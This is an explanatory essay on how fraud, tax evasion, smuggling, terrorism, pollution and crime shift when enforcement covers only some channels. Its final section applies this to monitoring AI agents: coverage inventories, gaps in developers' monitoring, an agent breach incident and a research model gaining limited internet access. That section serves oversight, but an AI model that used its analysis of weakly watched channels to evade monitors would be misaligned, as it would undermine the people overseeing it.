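Before the United States switched to chip cards, Nick Holland and Al Pascual, two analysts at Javelin Strategy & Research, disputed the standard view that the switch would push fraud online. In Digital Transactions' *How Two Payments Analysts Challenged ‘Settled’ Wisdom About EMV And Online Fraud*, Holland says of the fraudsters, "They already leapt online years ago." Online payments made up 8.5% of US electronic payment volume but nearly half of the fraud. On their view, online fraud would keep growing with online shopping whether or not shops had chip terminals.

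The rise in American online fraud losses mostly reflects the growth of online shopping, so it does not by itself prove displacement. Remote debit payments on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021. At a constant fraud rate of 14 basis points, that growth alone would have raised annual losses from about $500 million to about $2.5 billion. The actual rate rose from roughly 14 to 21 basis points between 2011 and 2019, a much smaller change than the fivefold growth in spending.

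But growth in shopping can't explain why fraud rose as a share of spending. In France, remote losses grew faster than remote spending after the new chips arrived, and King finds that American remote fraud grew three times as fast as remote payment volume between 2015 and 2016. Displacement is one possible cause in both countries. Others include large thefts of card data and better tools for using it. The steady increase on American debit cards began before the switch to chips, so chips can't have caused all of it.

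A flat rate of remote fraud wouldn't disprove displacement, either. If criminals who switch from in-store to remote fraud add 5 basis points to the rate, and better screening by online merchants removes 5, the rate stays the same even though the criminals have moved.

The more convincing evidence comes from places where fraud moved to another channel that had no chips, and where online shopping can't be the reason. King describes several:

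- Canada converted its credit cards before its national debit network. Debit card losses rose from C$104 million in 2008 to C$142 million in 2009, then fell to C$119 million as the debit conversion advanced.
- The Netherlands was slow to adopt chips while its neighbors were converting. Its debit fraud rate rose from less than 0.01% in 2005 to over 0.03% in 2009, mainly through skimming. Dutch debit cards didn't work for remote payments at all.
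- Fraud in the United States accounted for 14% of foreign losses on British cards in 2005 and 23% in 2010, by which time no European country was among the top five.

Australia is a later example. Its shops were liable for counterfeit fraud from 2013 and 2014, but its cash machines did not have to accept chips until the end of 2016. Counterfeit losses rose after shops became liable and fell sharply in 2017. King attributes this pattern to criminals exploiting the cash machines in the meantime.

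In each of these cases, fraud concentrated where the chip was missing, and in Canada, the Netherlands and Australia it fell once banks secured that channel. None of the cases was an experiment, and the Dutch rate might have risen anyway as skimming equipment became cheaper, but unrelated causes are unlikely to have produced this pattern in several countries.

### Strong customer authentication

Strong customer authentication is Europe's attempt to reduce fraud in online payments, as chip cards did in shops. Under European Union rules in force since 2020, a customer must normally confirm an electronic payment with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone registered with the bank. For a remote payment, the confirmation works only for that amount and recipient. Banks can skip the check for some payments, including small, contactless and regular payments and those they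 assess as low risk.

France had moved in this direction before the law required it. By 2017, 3-D Secure covered 41% of its remote card payments. King reports a fraud rate of 6 basis points for those payments, compared with 26 for remote payments overall. The overall remote rate had been 36.4 basis points two years earlier.

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, has the most detailed figures for the European Economic Area (EEA) as a whole. In 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the EEA was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. The gap is more impressive because banks are supposed to skip authentication mainly when risk is low. However, the unauthenticated group also includes payments that the rules don't cover, such as those a merchant initiates, so the difference may not be due to authentication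 alone.

The report also shows that card fraud rates were 17 times higher when the recipient's bank was outside the EEA, where the rules don't apply, than for domestic payments. But foreign payments were riskier long before strong authentication. In France in 2009, the rate of remote fraud across borders was already five times the domestic rate. Part of the gap must therefore come from other differences, such as weaker cooperation between banks in different countries.

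Bank transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than transfers without it. The regulators explain that banks use authentication for larger and riskier transfers, and skip it for those that fraudsters rarely target, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. Judging a monitor by comparing the cases it reviews with the cases it doesn't would be misleading for the same reason.

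There is also weak evidence that fraudsters target the exemptions from authentication. In 2024, remote card payments without authentication had fraud rates of 0.01% to 0.17%, depending on the reason for skipping it, compared with 0.033% for all card payments. The regulators suggest that fraudsters may be aiming at the commonly used exemptions. But remote payments are riskier in general, with an average fraud rate of 0.091%, and several of the exempted types were close to or below that average.

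### When the victim makes the payment

A fraudster who can't get past authentication can persuade the customer to send the money, perhaps to a fake investment fund or to someone posing as the bank's security team. This is called authorised push payment fraud. Authentication works as intended in these cases, because the account holder is making the payment. The EBA (2025) says strong authentication remains effective against the types of fraud it was designed for, but that the manipulation of payers needs new countermeasures.

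Payment fraud in the EEA reached €4.2 billion in 2024, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. The EBA and ECB divide it as follows:

| Payment type | Fraud in 2024 | Change from 2023 | Fraud rate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers | €2.5 billion | +24% | 0.001% |
| Cards | €1.3 billion | +4% | 0.033% |
| Direct debits, cash withdrawals and e-money | €349 million | +26% | 0.001% to 0.018% |

Transfers account for larger fraud losses than cards, but a euro spent by card is about 33 times as likely to go to a fraudster. The fraud rate for transfers is low because they include the very large sums that companies pay one another. Fraud rose 17% in a year, but the fraud rate by value across all payment types stayed at about 0.002% from 2022 to 2024.

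Manipulation of the payer accounted for 65% of transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024, which works out to about €1.3 billion and almost €1.9 billion. All other transfer fraud together shrank slightly. The increase of over €500 million in payer manipulation makes up about nine tenths of the growth in European payment fraud in 2024.

Other accounts of the same report give different totals because the report uses two measures. The figures above are the value of fraudulent payments. The other measure is the losses that somebody ended up bearing, which were €2.2 billion for transfers and €1.329 billion for cards. Each loss is counted in the year the bank books it, which may be later than the year of the fraud. Card losses rose 29% in 2024, while the value of fraudulent card payments rose 4%. Customers bore about 85% of the losses on transfers and 38% of those on cards.

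Instant transfers, which arrive within seconds, show even more clearly how much the choice of measure matters. Between 2022 and 2024, in the EU countries with full data, the number of instant transfers grew by 98% and the number of fraudulent ones by 175%. The total value of instant transfers grew by 74%, and the value of fraudulent ones by 59%. The fraud rate therefore rose when measured by number of payments but fell when measured by value.

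In Britain, UK Finance reports that losses from unauthorised fraud, where someone other than the customer makes the payment, fell 5% in 2025 to £703.4 million, while losses from authorised scams rose 19% to £576.4 million. There were 3.8 million unauthorised cases and about 248,000 authorised ones, which works out at roughly £184 per unauthorised case and £2,320 per scam.

It is tempting to conclude that criminals are moving from the first kind of fraud to the second, but the earlier years don't fit so neatly:

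| Losses (£ million) | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 783.8 | 730.4 | 726.9 | 708.7 | 744.2 | 703.4 |
| Authorised | 420.7 | 583.2 | 485.2 | 459.7 | 484.0 | 576.4 |

If criminals were simply switching between the two types of fraud, one line would tend to rise when the other fell. This happened in 2021 and 2025, but both lines fell in 2022 and 2023, and both rose in 2024. Scam losses were also slightly higher in 2021 than in 2025. Other factors, such as the pandemic, must have affected both types, and six years is a short period for detecting displacement.

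The series also starts too late to show whether authorised scams rose sharply when chips or 3-D Secure arrived. King notes that UK Finance first collected data on these scams for 2017, when they came to £236.0 million, almost a quarter of all the payment fraud it reported. The figures are comparable only from 2020. Until someone counts the fraud in a new channel, criminals who move there will appear to have stopped.

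Even perfect data on losses over time wouldn't show who committed the fraud. Running a romance scam for months takes different skills from copying cards at a fuel pump. The counterfeiters may have learned to run scams, or they may have stopped while other people took up scams because social media had made victims easier to find. Only the first would be displacement, but both would produce the same loss totals. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow individual offenders or compare banks that adopted a defense at different times.

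Criminals have also stayed with remote card fraud and adapted to the new checks. British remote card losses were about the same in 2016 and 2025, at £432.3 million and £423.5 million. But the number of cases more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, and the average loss per case fell from £300 to £132. UK Finance says criminals now trick customers into revealing the one-time codes their banks send them, but it still credits the codes with reducing the average loss.

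### How banks responded

After introducing chip cards, banks responded to fraud mainly by strengthening the channel that chips didn't cover, with 3-D Secure, automated fraud scoring and eventually strong authentication. Checking the customer's identity doesn't stop scams in which the customer makes the payment, so banks began to check the recipient instead. British banks compare the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the names don't match. A similar check became mandatory in the euro area in October 2025, so the figures for 2024 only partly reflect it.

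These checks work best against scams that divert a payment meant for a real payee, such as a false invoice with the fraudster's account number. They do much less against a fraudster who gives the real name on the account and asks for money in return for goods or profits that never arrive. British losses fit this pattern. Scams that divert payments caused over half of authorised losses in 2020 and under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams that promise goods or profits rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million, including £221.5 million from investment scams.

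This may be the best hint of displacement in the British scam figures, since the fraud that banks could check for declined while other fraud grew. The timing is uncertain, however, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realize they were defrauded, and UK Finance counts a loss only when someone confirms the fraud. Some of the 2025 losses therefore began much earlier.

Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most victims of these scams for payments of up to £85,000 within the UK. In the first year, victims recovered 88% of the losses covered by the rules. Reimbursement gives banks a stronger reason to stop suspicious transfers, but UK Finance argues that it doesn't stop the fraud. Its members pay the refunds, so they have an interest in sharing the cost with social media and telephone companies. They still have a reasonable case, since by their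 figures 66% of scams in 2025 started online and another 17% by phone or text.

Some newer measures therefore target scams before the victim reaches the payment screen. Mobile networks send banks live signals that a customer may be in the middle of a scam. In a trial with one large online platform, information from the banks raised detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. Branch staff can also call the police when a customer seems to be paying under pressure. In April 2025 an employee did so for two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 and come back for another £15,000. The police arrested the roofers in their van outside.

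## Displacement under tax, pollution and crime enforcement

Studies of tax, pollution and crime enforcement give better evidence of displacement than fraud losses do, because researchers could compare people who faced a new check with people who didn't, or observe what happened when the official monitor was off. Displacement was nearly complete in some of these settings and hard to detect in others.

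### Another line of the tax form

In 2011 and 2012, Ecuador's tax authority emailed almost 8,000 notices to firms whose past tax returns showed less revenue than the authority had calculated from reports by their customers, credit card companies, banks and the customs service. But firms pay tax on profit, so a firm that admits to more revenue can cancel most of the extra tax by claiming more costs. The authority had only partial records of costs and couldn't check the rest without a full audit.

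Carrillo and colleagues compared each firm's return before and after the notice. Only 19%, 11% and 16% of firms filed an amended return in the three rounds of notices. Firms that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue. They most often put the extra costs on a line called "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

In the two rounds where the notice included the authority's own figure, these firms declared 93 cents of every missing dollar. They also added 96 cents in costs for each extra dollar they declared, so taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per missing dollar (0.93 × (1 − 0.96)).

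The notices brought in about $2 million. If every firm in those two rounds had declared the missing revenue and changed nothing else, the authority would have collected $193 million. Most of the shortfall came from firms that ignored the notice. Those that amended would have owed only about $23 million more without the added costs, and this displacement eliminated most of that amount.

The study has no randomly chosen control group, and the authority picked firms with large discrepancies. Still, fewer than 1% of the firms that got no notice amended their returns, so the notices almost certainly caused the changes. It is less certain that the added costs were false. Some Ecuadorian firms leave out real costs as well as revenue, because a small firm with a normal-looking profit rate attracts less attention. A firm that had to admit to more revenue might then have claimed real costs it had previously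 left out. Carrillo and colleagues think at least some of the added costs were fake, because the amounts closely matched the added revenue and firms favored the lines that were hardest to check.

### Another way through customs

Around 1990, the Philippines required inspectors to examine imports from nine countries, including Japan and Taiwan, before the goods left port. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so smugglers split their goods into small batches or declared a false value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning either time. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) uses imports from all other countries, which needed no inspection, as a comparison group.

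Importers responded to each change. Shipments worth between $500 and $2,500 from the nine countries rose sharply as a share of imports after the first change and fell just as sharply after the second. Importers could then turn to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could bring in materials without inspection or duty. Some importers reportedly diverted these goods to the domestic market.

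Relative to the comparison countries, the share of imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points, while the share going to the zones rose by 2.7 points. Yang estimates a net rise of 1 point across all the routes he could observe, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. That is consistent with complete displacement, but also with a fall of 1.5 points in duty avoidance.

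Yang's model explains how enforcement could increase smuggling. An importer who owes T in duties and smuggles a share s of the goods gains

Ts − γs² − F

where F is the fixed cost of a smuggling method and γ measures how fast its risks and other costs grow with the amount smuggled. The best share to smuggle is T/2γ, which gains T²/4γ − F.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an importer owes 100. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a γ of 100, so the importer could smuggle half the goods and gain 25. Using a zone has a fixed cost of 20 and a γ of 62.5, for a net gain of 20, so the importer splits shipments. If new inspections double γ for split shipments, that method gains only 12.5. The importer then switches to a zone and smuggles 80% of the goods.

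An importer that owes only 50 can't recover the cost of the zone, so it keeps splitting shipments and cuts smuggling from 25% of its goods to 12.5%. The same inspections halve smuggling by the small importer and increase it by more than half for the large one.

The Philippine data fit this prediction. More trade moved to the zones in products with high tariffs and large import volumes. For a product group with a near-average import volume, such as paper, a tariff 10 points higher would have moved another 1.6% of imports into the zones. The effect of tariffs is also evidence that importers wanted to avoid duties, since someone who only wanted to avoid the delay of an inspection would not care about the tariff.

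Yang estimates that the lower limits cost the government a net $36.8 million over 15 months, including $28 million in extra inspection fees. The main uncertainty is how much of the shift was illegal. A manufacturer that had been smuggling its materials might have moved its factory into a zone, where it could legally import them duty-free. Yang also couldn't observe goods that bypassed customs, so total displacement may have been larger than he measured.

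### Metal detectors and other attacks

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, after a wave of hijackings. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, modeling several types of attack together to detect whether one rose as another fell. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges in which attackers held hostages in a building all increased.

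The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes Enders's result as one-for-one substitution, in which the detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the total number of incidents. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention practices, summarizes a review that pooled five studies of airport security and found a similar pattern. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, and the combined change was not statistically significant.

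This is weaker evidence of displacement than the tax and customs studies. A non-significant combined change could mean that every prevented hijacking was replaced by another attack, or that the counts were too noisy to show a real fall. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not five independent tests. There was also no comparison group of terrorists who could still board planes unchecked, and political events in the 1970s might have increased kidnappings anyway.

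Even replacing each hijacking with exactly one attack of another kind would change the harm, because a hijacking can endanger hundreds of passengers, whereas a kidnapping may have one victim. The figure for other attacks also combines bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking, so it is little help in judging whether the public was safer.

### Clean air one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air and checks compliance with ground monitors. To save money, many monitors run only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to examine pollution on the other five days, covering 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013.

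Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on average on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and it was close to zero when the air had been clean. There was no gap around sites with daily monitoring, and the gap disappeared where a monitor closed. Weather and traffic don't follow the six-day monitoring cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

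Zou finds little evidence that pollution moved from monitored days to unmonitored ones. After monitors closed, pollution rose on the days they would have monitored and hardly changed on the others, compared with sites in the same state that stayed open. If polluters had been postponing their emissions, pollution on the other days should have fallen. They seem to have cut pollution on monitored days and carried on as usual the rest of the time. Because the monitors recorded unusually clean days, they made the air look better than it was, even without displacement.

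Local governments may have helped lower pollution on monitored days. The EPA penalizes whole counties for exceeding the limits and can block their highway funding. When cities expect bad air, they issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou also found large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days in places with many wood-product factories, which typically run at about 60% of capacity and so can choose when to produce more easily than power plants that run around the clock.

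More frequent monitoring appears to reduce the gap. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found a response at some of these sites that were far from a daily monitor. The EPA tends to monitor more often in more polluted areas, so the sites also differ in other ways. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run daily.

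The satellite measures the whole column of air beneath it, so it can't show which factory or driver was responsible. It passes over at about 10:30 in the morning, so it also misses anything that happens only at night. The uncertainty in the estimates of how pollution changed on each type of day is larger than the 1.6% gap, so some displacement between days could have gone undetected.

### Switching off the monitor

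Local governments often operate the monitors that determine whether they face penalties, which gives them a reason to skip readings on days when pollution is high. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a test for this. Local governments issue air quality alerts based on their own pollution forecasts, so an alert shows that officials expected bad air. If a monitor records less often on alert days than on other days, someone may be switching it off on purpose.

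They first tried the test on a monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, that officials may have shut down deliberately during the 2013 "Bridgegate" traffic jam. Its sampling rate was 33% lower on alert days. With a drop of that size, a monitor that normally recorded on 90 days out of 100 would record on about 60. It doesn't mean that pollution was 33% higher than the records showed.

Mu and colleagues then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 65 of them by chance, so the researchers used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests and looked for groups of suspicious monitors in the same area. They found such groups in 14 metropolitan areas.

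Those 14 areas are leads for an investigator, not proven cases of cheating. Equipment might fail more often in the hot weather that can bring smog, for example. But a monitor that runs on 90% of days covers much less than 90% of the harm if it misses the worst days, and the pollution on those days goes unmeasured without having to move.

### Police at hot spots

About half of crime happens in a small number of places that criminologists call hot spots. Many police departments send extra patrols to them, and critics have long objected that offenders will just move around the corner. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests of such programs from 65 studies, 27 of which were randomized trials. In 62 of the tests, crime or disorder fell noticeably compared with places that had ordinary policing.

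In an early trial in Minneapolis, researchers identified 110 hot spots, which were clusters of addresses with many emergency calls, and randomly chose 55 to receive about twice as much police presence as the rest. To look for displacement, researchers usually draw a zone around each hot spot and compare how crime changed in the zones around hot spots with extra patrols and in the zones around the others. A relative increase suggests that crime moved there, while a relative decrease suggests that the patrols also reduced crime nearby, which is called a diffusion of benefits.

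Researchers measured whether crime moved into the surrounding area or fell there too in 46 of the 78 tests. Overall, Braga and colleagues found that crime was more likely to fall in the surrounding area than to move into it. An earlier review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (2011), concluded that displacement was rarely total. Among the exceptions, Braga and colleagues mention a large trial in Bogotá, Colombia, that found modest displacement.

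Braga and colleagues describe the average effect at the hot spots as small. *Does hot spots policing have meaningful impacts on crime?* (2026) argues that the usual statistic, which Braga and colleagues also used, is misleading when applied to places, and puts the average reduction at 16%. The size of the reduction limits how much crime could have been displaced. If the 16% figure is right, a meaningful amount could have moved.

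These studies could still miss displacement beyond the next few streets. Suppose extra patrols prevent 100 crimes at a hot spot and all 100 happen somewhere else. If they moved to a surrounding zone that normally has 200 crimes, the 50% increase would be easy to detect, but if they spread across a city with 20,000 crimes, the increase would be 0.5%, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Burglars might also turn to a different kind of crime, which a count of nearby burglaries would not show.

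A study in Jersey City was designed to look for displacement around one drug market and one prostitution area. Braga and colleagues cite it as an example of benefits spreading to nearby places. The researchers had also planned to include a burglary hot spot, but dropped it because the police did too little there to test for displacement.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may come from where researchers looked for displacement. Carrillo and colleagues could see the cost lines on the same tax returns, and Yang had records of every shipment that passed through formal customs. Researchers who study policing mostly count crimes in the neighboring streets. Even with perfect data, though, there are good reasons to expect tax enforcement to cause more displacement than policing a street corner.

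The most obvious difference is how hard it is to switch. An Ecuadorian firm that was already amending its return only had to type a larger number on another line. A drug dealer who leaves a street corner may lose a hiding place, a steady flow of customers and the protection of knowing the area. Hot spots form where there are such advantages, and the next street often lacks them.

Still, high switching costs do not prevent displacement when enough money is at stake. Setting up in an export processing zone was expensive, but importers with large duties to avoid did so anyway. A defender should therefore compare the cost of switching with what the adversary would gain over all future attempts, since a one-time cost that deters a petty thief may be trivial to an organized group.

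Displacement also depends on how close a substitute the other channel is. To a firm that wants to pay less tax, a dollar of overstated costs is as good as a dollar of hidden revenue. A group that hijacks planes to win concessions may be able to take hostages in an embassy instead, though this attracts less attention. Much street crime happens because an offender comes across an easy target with nobody watching. If a police car is there, the offender may go home, because he never planned to commit a certain number of robberies that week. Similarly, a driver who leaves the car at home on a monitored day has no reason to drive twice as far the day after.

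The visibility of the coverage has a less predictable effect. People who can see exactly where coverage ends can move just past it, as Philippine importers did when they declared shipments just under the new limit. The edge of a police patrol is harder to see, so offenders may avoid the next block too, which is probably one reason crime also falls around patrolled hot spots.

A monitor should sometimes reveal what it knows. In the first round in Ecuador, the notices told firms that they had declared too little revenue but not how much was missing. Those firms declared only 36 cents per missing dollar, compared with 93 cents when the notice gave the figure. Apparently they underestimated what the authority knew, and weak enforcement meant that a low guess carried little risk. The comparison between rounds was not randomized, but the difference is large. Uncertainty about monitoring helps a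 defender when adversaries overestimate the monitoring and hurts when they underestimate it. With either kind of notice, firms offset nearly all of the extra revenue they declared by also declaring extra costs.

The same explanation fits chip cards, since counterfeiters could keep using their skills and equipment wherever shops still accepted the magnetic stripe. Yang notes that earlier studies usually found little displacement, and argues that it is likely to be larger when enforcement targets only one of several ways to commit the same crime. The tax and customs cases fit that description well, and better than most hot spots do.

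The table compares the amount that moved with the amount that enforcement removed from the watched channel. The percentages are only roughly comparable because they are based on different units, from dollars to attacks. The table omits Mu and colleagues' result because they measured gaps in monitoring, not the movement of pollution.

| Study | What fell in the watched channel | Where it went | Share that moved |
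|---|---|---|---|
| Carrillo and colleagues | Unreported revenue, among firms that amended | Extra costs on the same tax return | About 96% |
| Yang | Small shipments, by 1.7% of imports | Duty-free zones, up by 2.7% of imports | About 160%, with a wide margin of error |
| CrimeSolutions | Hijackings, by about 6.3 per period | Other terrorist attacks, up by about 6.8 | About 110%, with weak evidence of cause |
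| Zou | Pollution on monitored days | No clear increase on other days | Close to zero |
| Braga and colleagues | Crime at hot spots | Nearby crime more likely to fall than rise | Below zero on balance, but distant moves could go unseen |

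## How much of an AI agent's activity is monitored

Yang could follow Philippine imports from one route to another because customs kept records of all the official routes. A company that runs AI agents needs a similar overview, a coverage inventory, before it can judge where harmful activity might go. The inventory lists every channel through which an agent can act, the harm possible in each, the records the company keeps, which monitor reads them, and how soon.

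### Building a coverage inventory

The best place to start is the agent's permissions: the tools it can call, the accounts it can use and the networks it can reach. Starting from the monitoring logs is easier, but it leaves out any channel that produces no log, and those are the channels the company most needs to find. Part of an inventory for an invented software company might look like this:

| Channel | Possible harm | Record | Monitor | Delay |
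|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to shared code | A hidden flaw reaches customers | History of edits | AI reviewer, then an engineer | None, since review comes first |
| Commands on the agent's machine | Deleted or stolen files | Command log | AI reviewer | 20 minutes |
| Requests to outside websites | Leaked data, damage to other organizations | Network log | Rules for unusual traffic | 5 minutes |
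| Messages to other agents | One agent's bad plan spreads | Stored messages | None | Never read |
| Research reports | False safety results | Finished report | A colleague who reads it | Days |

The company already stores the messages between agents, so it could cover that channel by running a monitor on them. Whether a delay is short enough depends on how fast the harm happens. Twenty minutes is quick enough to catch an agent that is slowly spoiling a research project, but too slow to save files that have no backup.

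An inventory of channels and their monitors needs several rows for most channels, because an agent may run the same command during coding work, a training run or a safety test, and a different monitor may be responsible for each. At TD Bank, such an inventory would have listed no monitor for clearinghouse transfers.

Staff also need to check that the inventory is accurate. One way is to send harmless test activity through each channel and see whether it reaches the monitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators do this, and it describes three ways coverage can fall short: a company may exempt some activity, its sorting rules may send risky work to a weak monitor, or its records may be incomplete.

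Incomplete records also cause coverage to be overstated, because unrecorded activity is left out of the total. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts they studied after the Hugging Face break-in. A monitor that read every one of those transcripts would appear to cover all the activity but would actually cover about 90% of it.

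An inventory of agents' tools goes out of date quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that tools for direct action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

### Coverage maps in computer security

Security teams have kept similar lists for years. Many use ATT&CK, the nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used. A team marks each technique it has a detection rule for, and may then report that it covers, say, 80 out of 100.

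That count can badly overstate protection, because it only shows that a rule exists. The rule may recognize one password-stealing program and miss a dozen others, or run on office laptops but not on servers. Suppose the 80 rules run on 70% of the company's machines and recognize half of the ways to carry out each technique. If attackers spread their attempts evenly over techniques and machines, the team will catch

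0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28

or 28% of them. Attackers who have some idea of the map won't spread their attempts evenly, so the real figure could be lower still.

Counting rows in an agent inventory can easily lead to the same mistake. The hypothetical software company monitors four of its five channels, or 80%, but the monitor on one of those four is a colleague who sees only the finished report.

### The denominator decides the figure

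Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions in a month and its monitor reviews 999,000 of them, so coverage is 99.9%. Suppose also that only 4,000 sessions involve sensitive access, for example to the files that make up an unreleased model, and that these include all 1,000 unreviewed sessions. The monitor then reviews 3,000 of the 4,000 sensitive sessions, or 75%.

Both figures are correct, but if an agent needs sensitive access to do serious harm, the coverage formula should use 75%. With a detection rate of 90%, the monitor would then catch about 68% of serious attacks, compared with 90% if the formula used the headline figure.

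Gaps in monitoring can fall where they are most dangerous even if nobody is hiding anything. Sensitive work often runs on separate systems with tighter rules about who can read the logs, and connecting a general monitor to those systems may take longer.

Coverage also depends on the unit counted. If the 1,000 unreviewed sessions had 2,000 actions each and the others averaged 20, the monitor reviewed 19.98 million of 21.98 million actions, or about 91%. The company could truthfully publish 99.9%, 91% or 75%. It could also count a session as monitored whether a strong monitor read all of it or a weak one only skimmed it, so a coverage figure should come with the unit and the name of the monitor.

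### What developers disclose

OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, about the same headline figure as in the example. But the Hugging Face break-in arose in a category of activity that the company's reasoning monitors did not cover. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses the case to argue that coverage can be high in one category while important gaps remain in another.

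Outsiders who looked at several categories of agent traffic got a wider range. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports estimates from the summer of 2026 that 99.2% of traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was eligible for monitoring, compared with 75% to 94% of agent traffic from its strongest models. The strongest models could presumably do the most damage. Eligible traffic was not necessarily reviewed, so actual coverage may have been lower than these figures.

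OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, announcing the first extension in August 2026 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models at least as capable as one called Sol. The new requirements also cover evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Monitoring had already applied since August 7 whenever Astra, a stronger, then-unreleased model, used tools.

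The August rule depended on OpenAI's judgment of how capable a model was. That was a weakness, because the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had attributed the lack of monitoring before the July incident to OpenAI underestimating its model. By November the company had a broader rule. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company monitors all internal uses that involve tools and all activity by its most capable research models. OpenAI can tell whether a model is using a tool without correctly estimating the model's abilities.

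Some evidence suggests that the extra monitoring is useful. OpenAI says its monitors detected a research model gaining limited internet access, after which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. But a company learns about such cases mainly when its monitors catch them, so one success can't show how many others they missed. Random audits can help estimate that number. "All" describes what OpenAI intends to monitor. Finding out how much it actually monitors requires comparing the activity that took place with the activity that reached a monitor.

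The appendix on internal monitoring in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers training and evaluations separately and includes a section on the monitoring system's limitations. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a snapshot of how well the company oversees its agents' actions. But as of September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* found that developers did not disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitored. Readers can't work out that fraction from OpenAI's 0.1% figure unless they know which activity OpenAI excluded from the total.

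### What GovAI asks them to disclose

GovAI recommends that companies report the monitored fraction separately for each deployment type, so that readers don't take a high figure for coding to represent the others. It also asks for the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the fraction of those that the reviewer escalates, and the time between an attack and its detection. The two fractions are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, and GovAI separately recommends that they do.

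With these numbers, an outsider could estimate how well the whole system works. Here is what a company might report, again with invented figures:

| Deployment type | Monitored | Test attacks reaching a reviewer | Escalated by the reviewer | Caught overall | Typical time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 99% | 80% | 90% | 71% | 20 minutes |
| Training runs | 90% | 60% | 90% | 49% | 3 hours |
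| Safety research | 75% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 2 days |

The "caught overall" column is the product of the three before it. This assumes that attacks are as common in monitored activity as in unmonitored activity, so the figures are too high if an agent can tell the two apart. A reader would still learn far more from the table than from the 99% alone. An agent trying to do harm without being stopped would have the best chance in safety research, where the company catches 30% of attacks and takes two days to do so.

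Companies now publish figures for only parts of such a table. Anthropic has reported that its monitor flags more than 80% of synthetic attacks. It acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarizes the flagged cases and people review them, and that it occasionally changes its filters without checking how many attacks the new version misses. If the later stages kept 70% of the flagged attacks, an 80% catch rate would fall to 56% by the time a person could act.

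Time to detection also needs a careful definition. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, but accounts differ on when the clock starts. Constantin says it starts with the concerning activity, while Maundrill (2026), in *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, says it starts when the system detects that activity. If a monitor detected an attack after a week and raised an alert ten minutes later, it would meet the target only by Maundrill's account. GovAI asks for the time from the attack itself, which is the more useful measure. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, so nearly all of the delay that matters comes before that instruction.

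### What wider coverage costs

Most of these distinctions would disappear if developers could review everything with their best monitor, but monitoring takes computing power. OpenAI's newest monitoring, which checks a model's activations at every token (a word or part of a word), adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. Developers therefore tend to run monitors that need little computing on most activity and save the strong ones for work they consider risky.

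Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the overhead of its classifiers for rule-breaking outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light check flagged. However, anything the light check misses never gets the thorough check.

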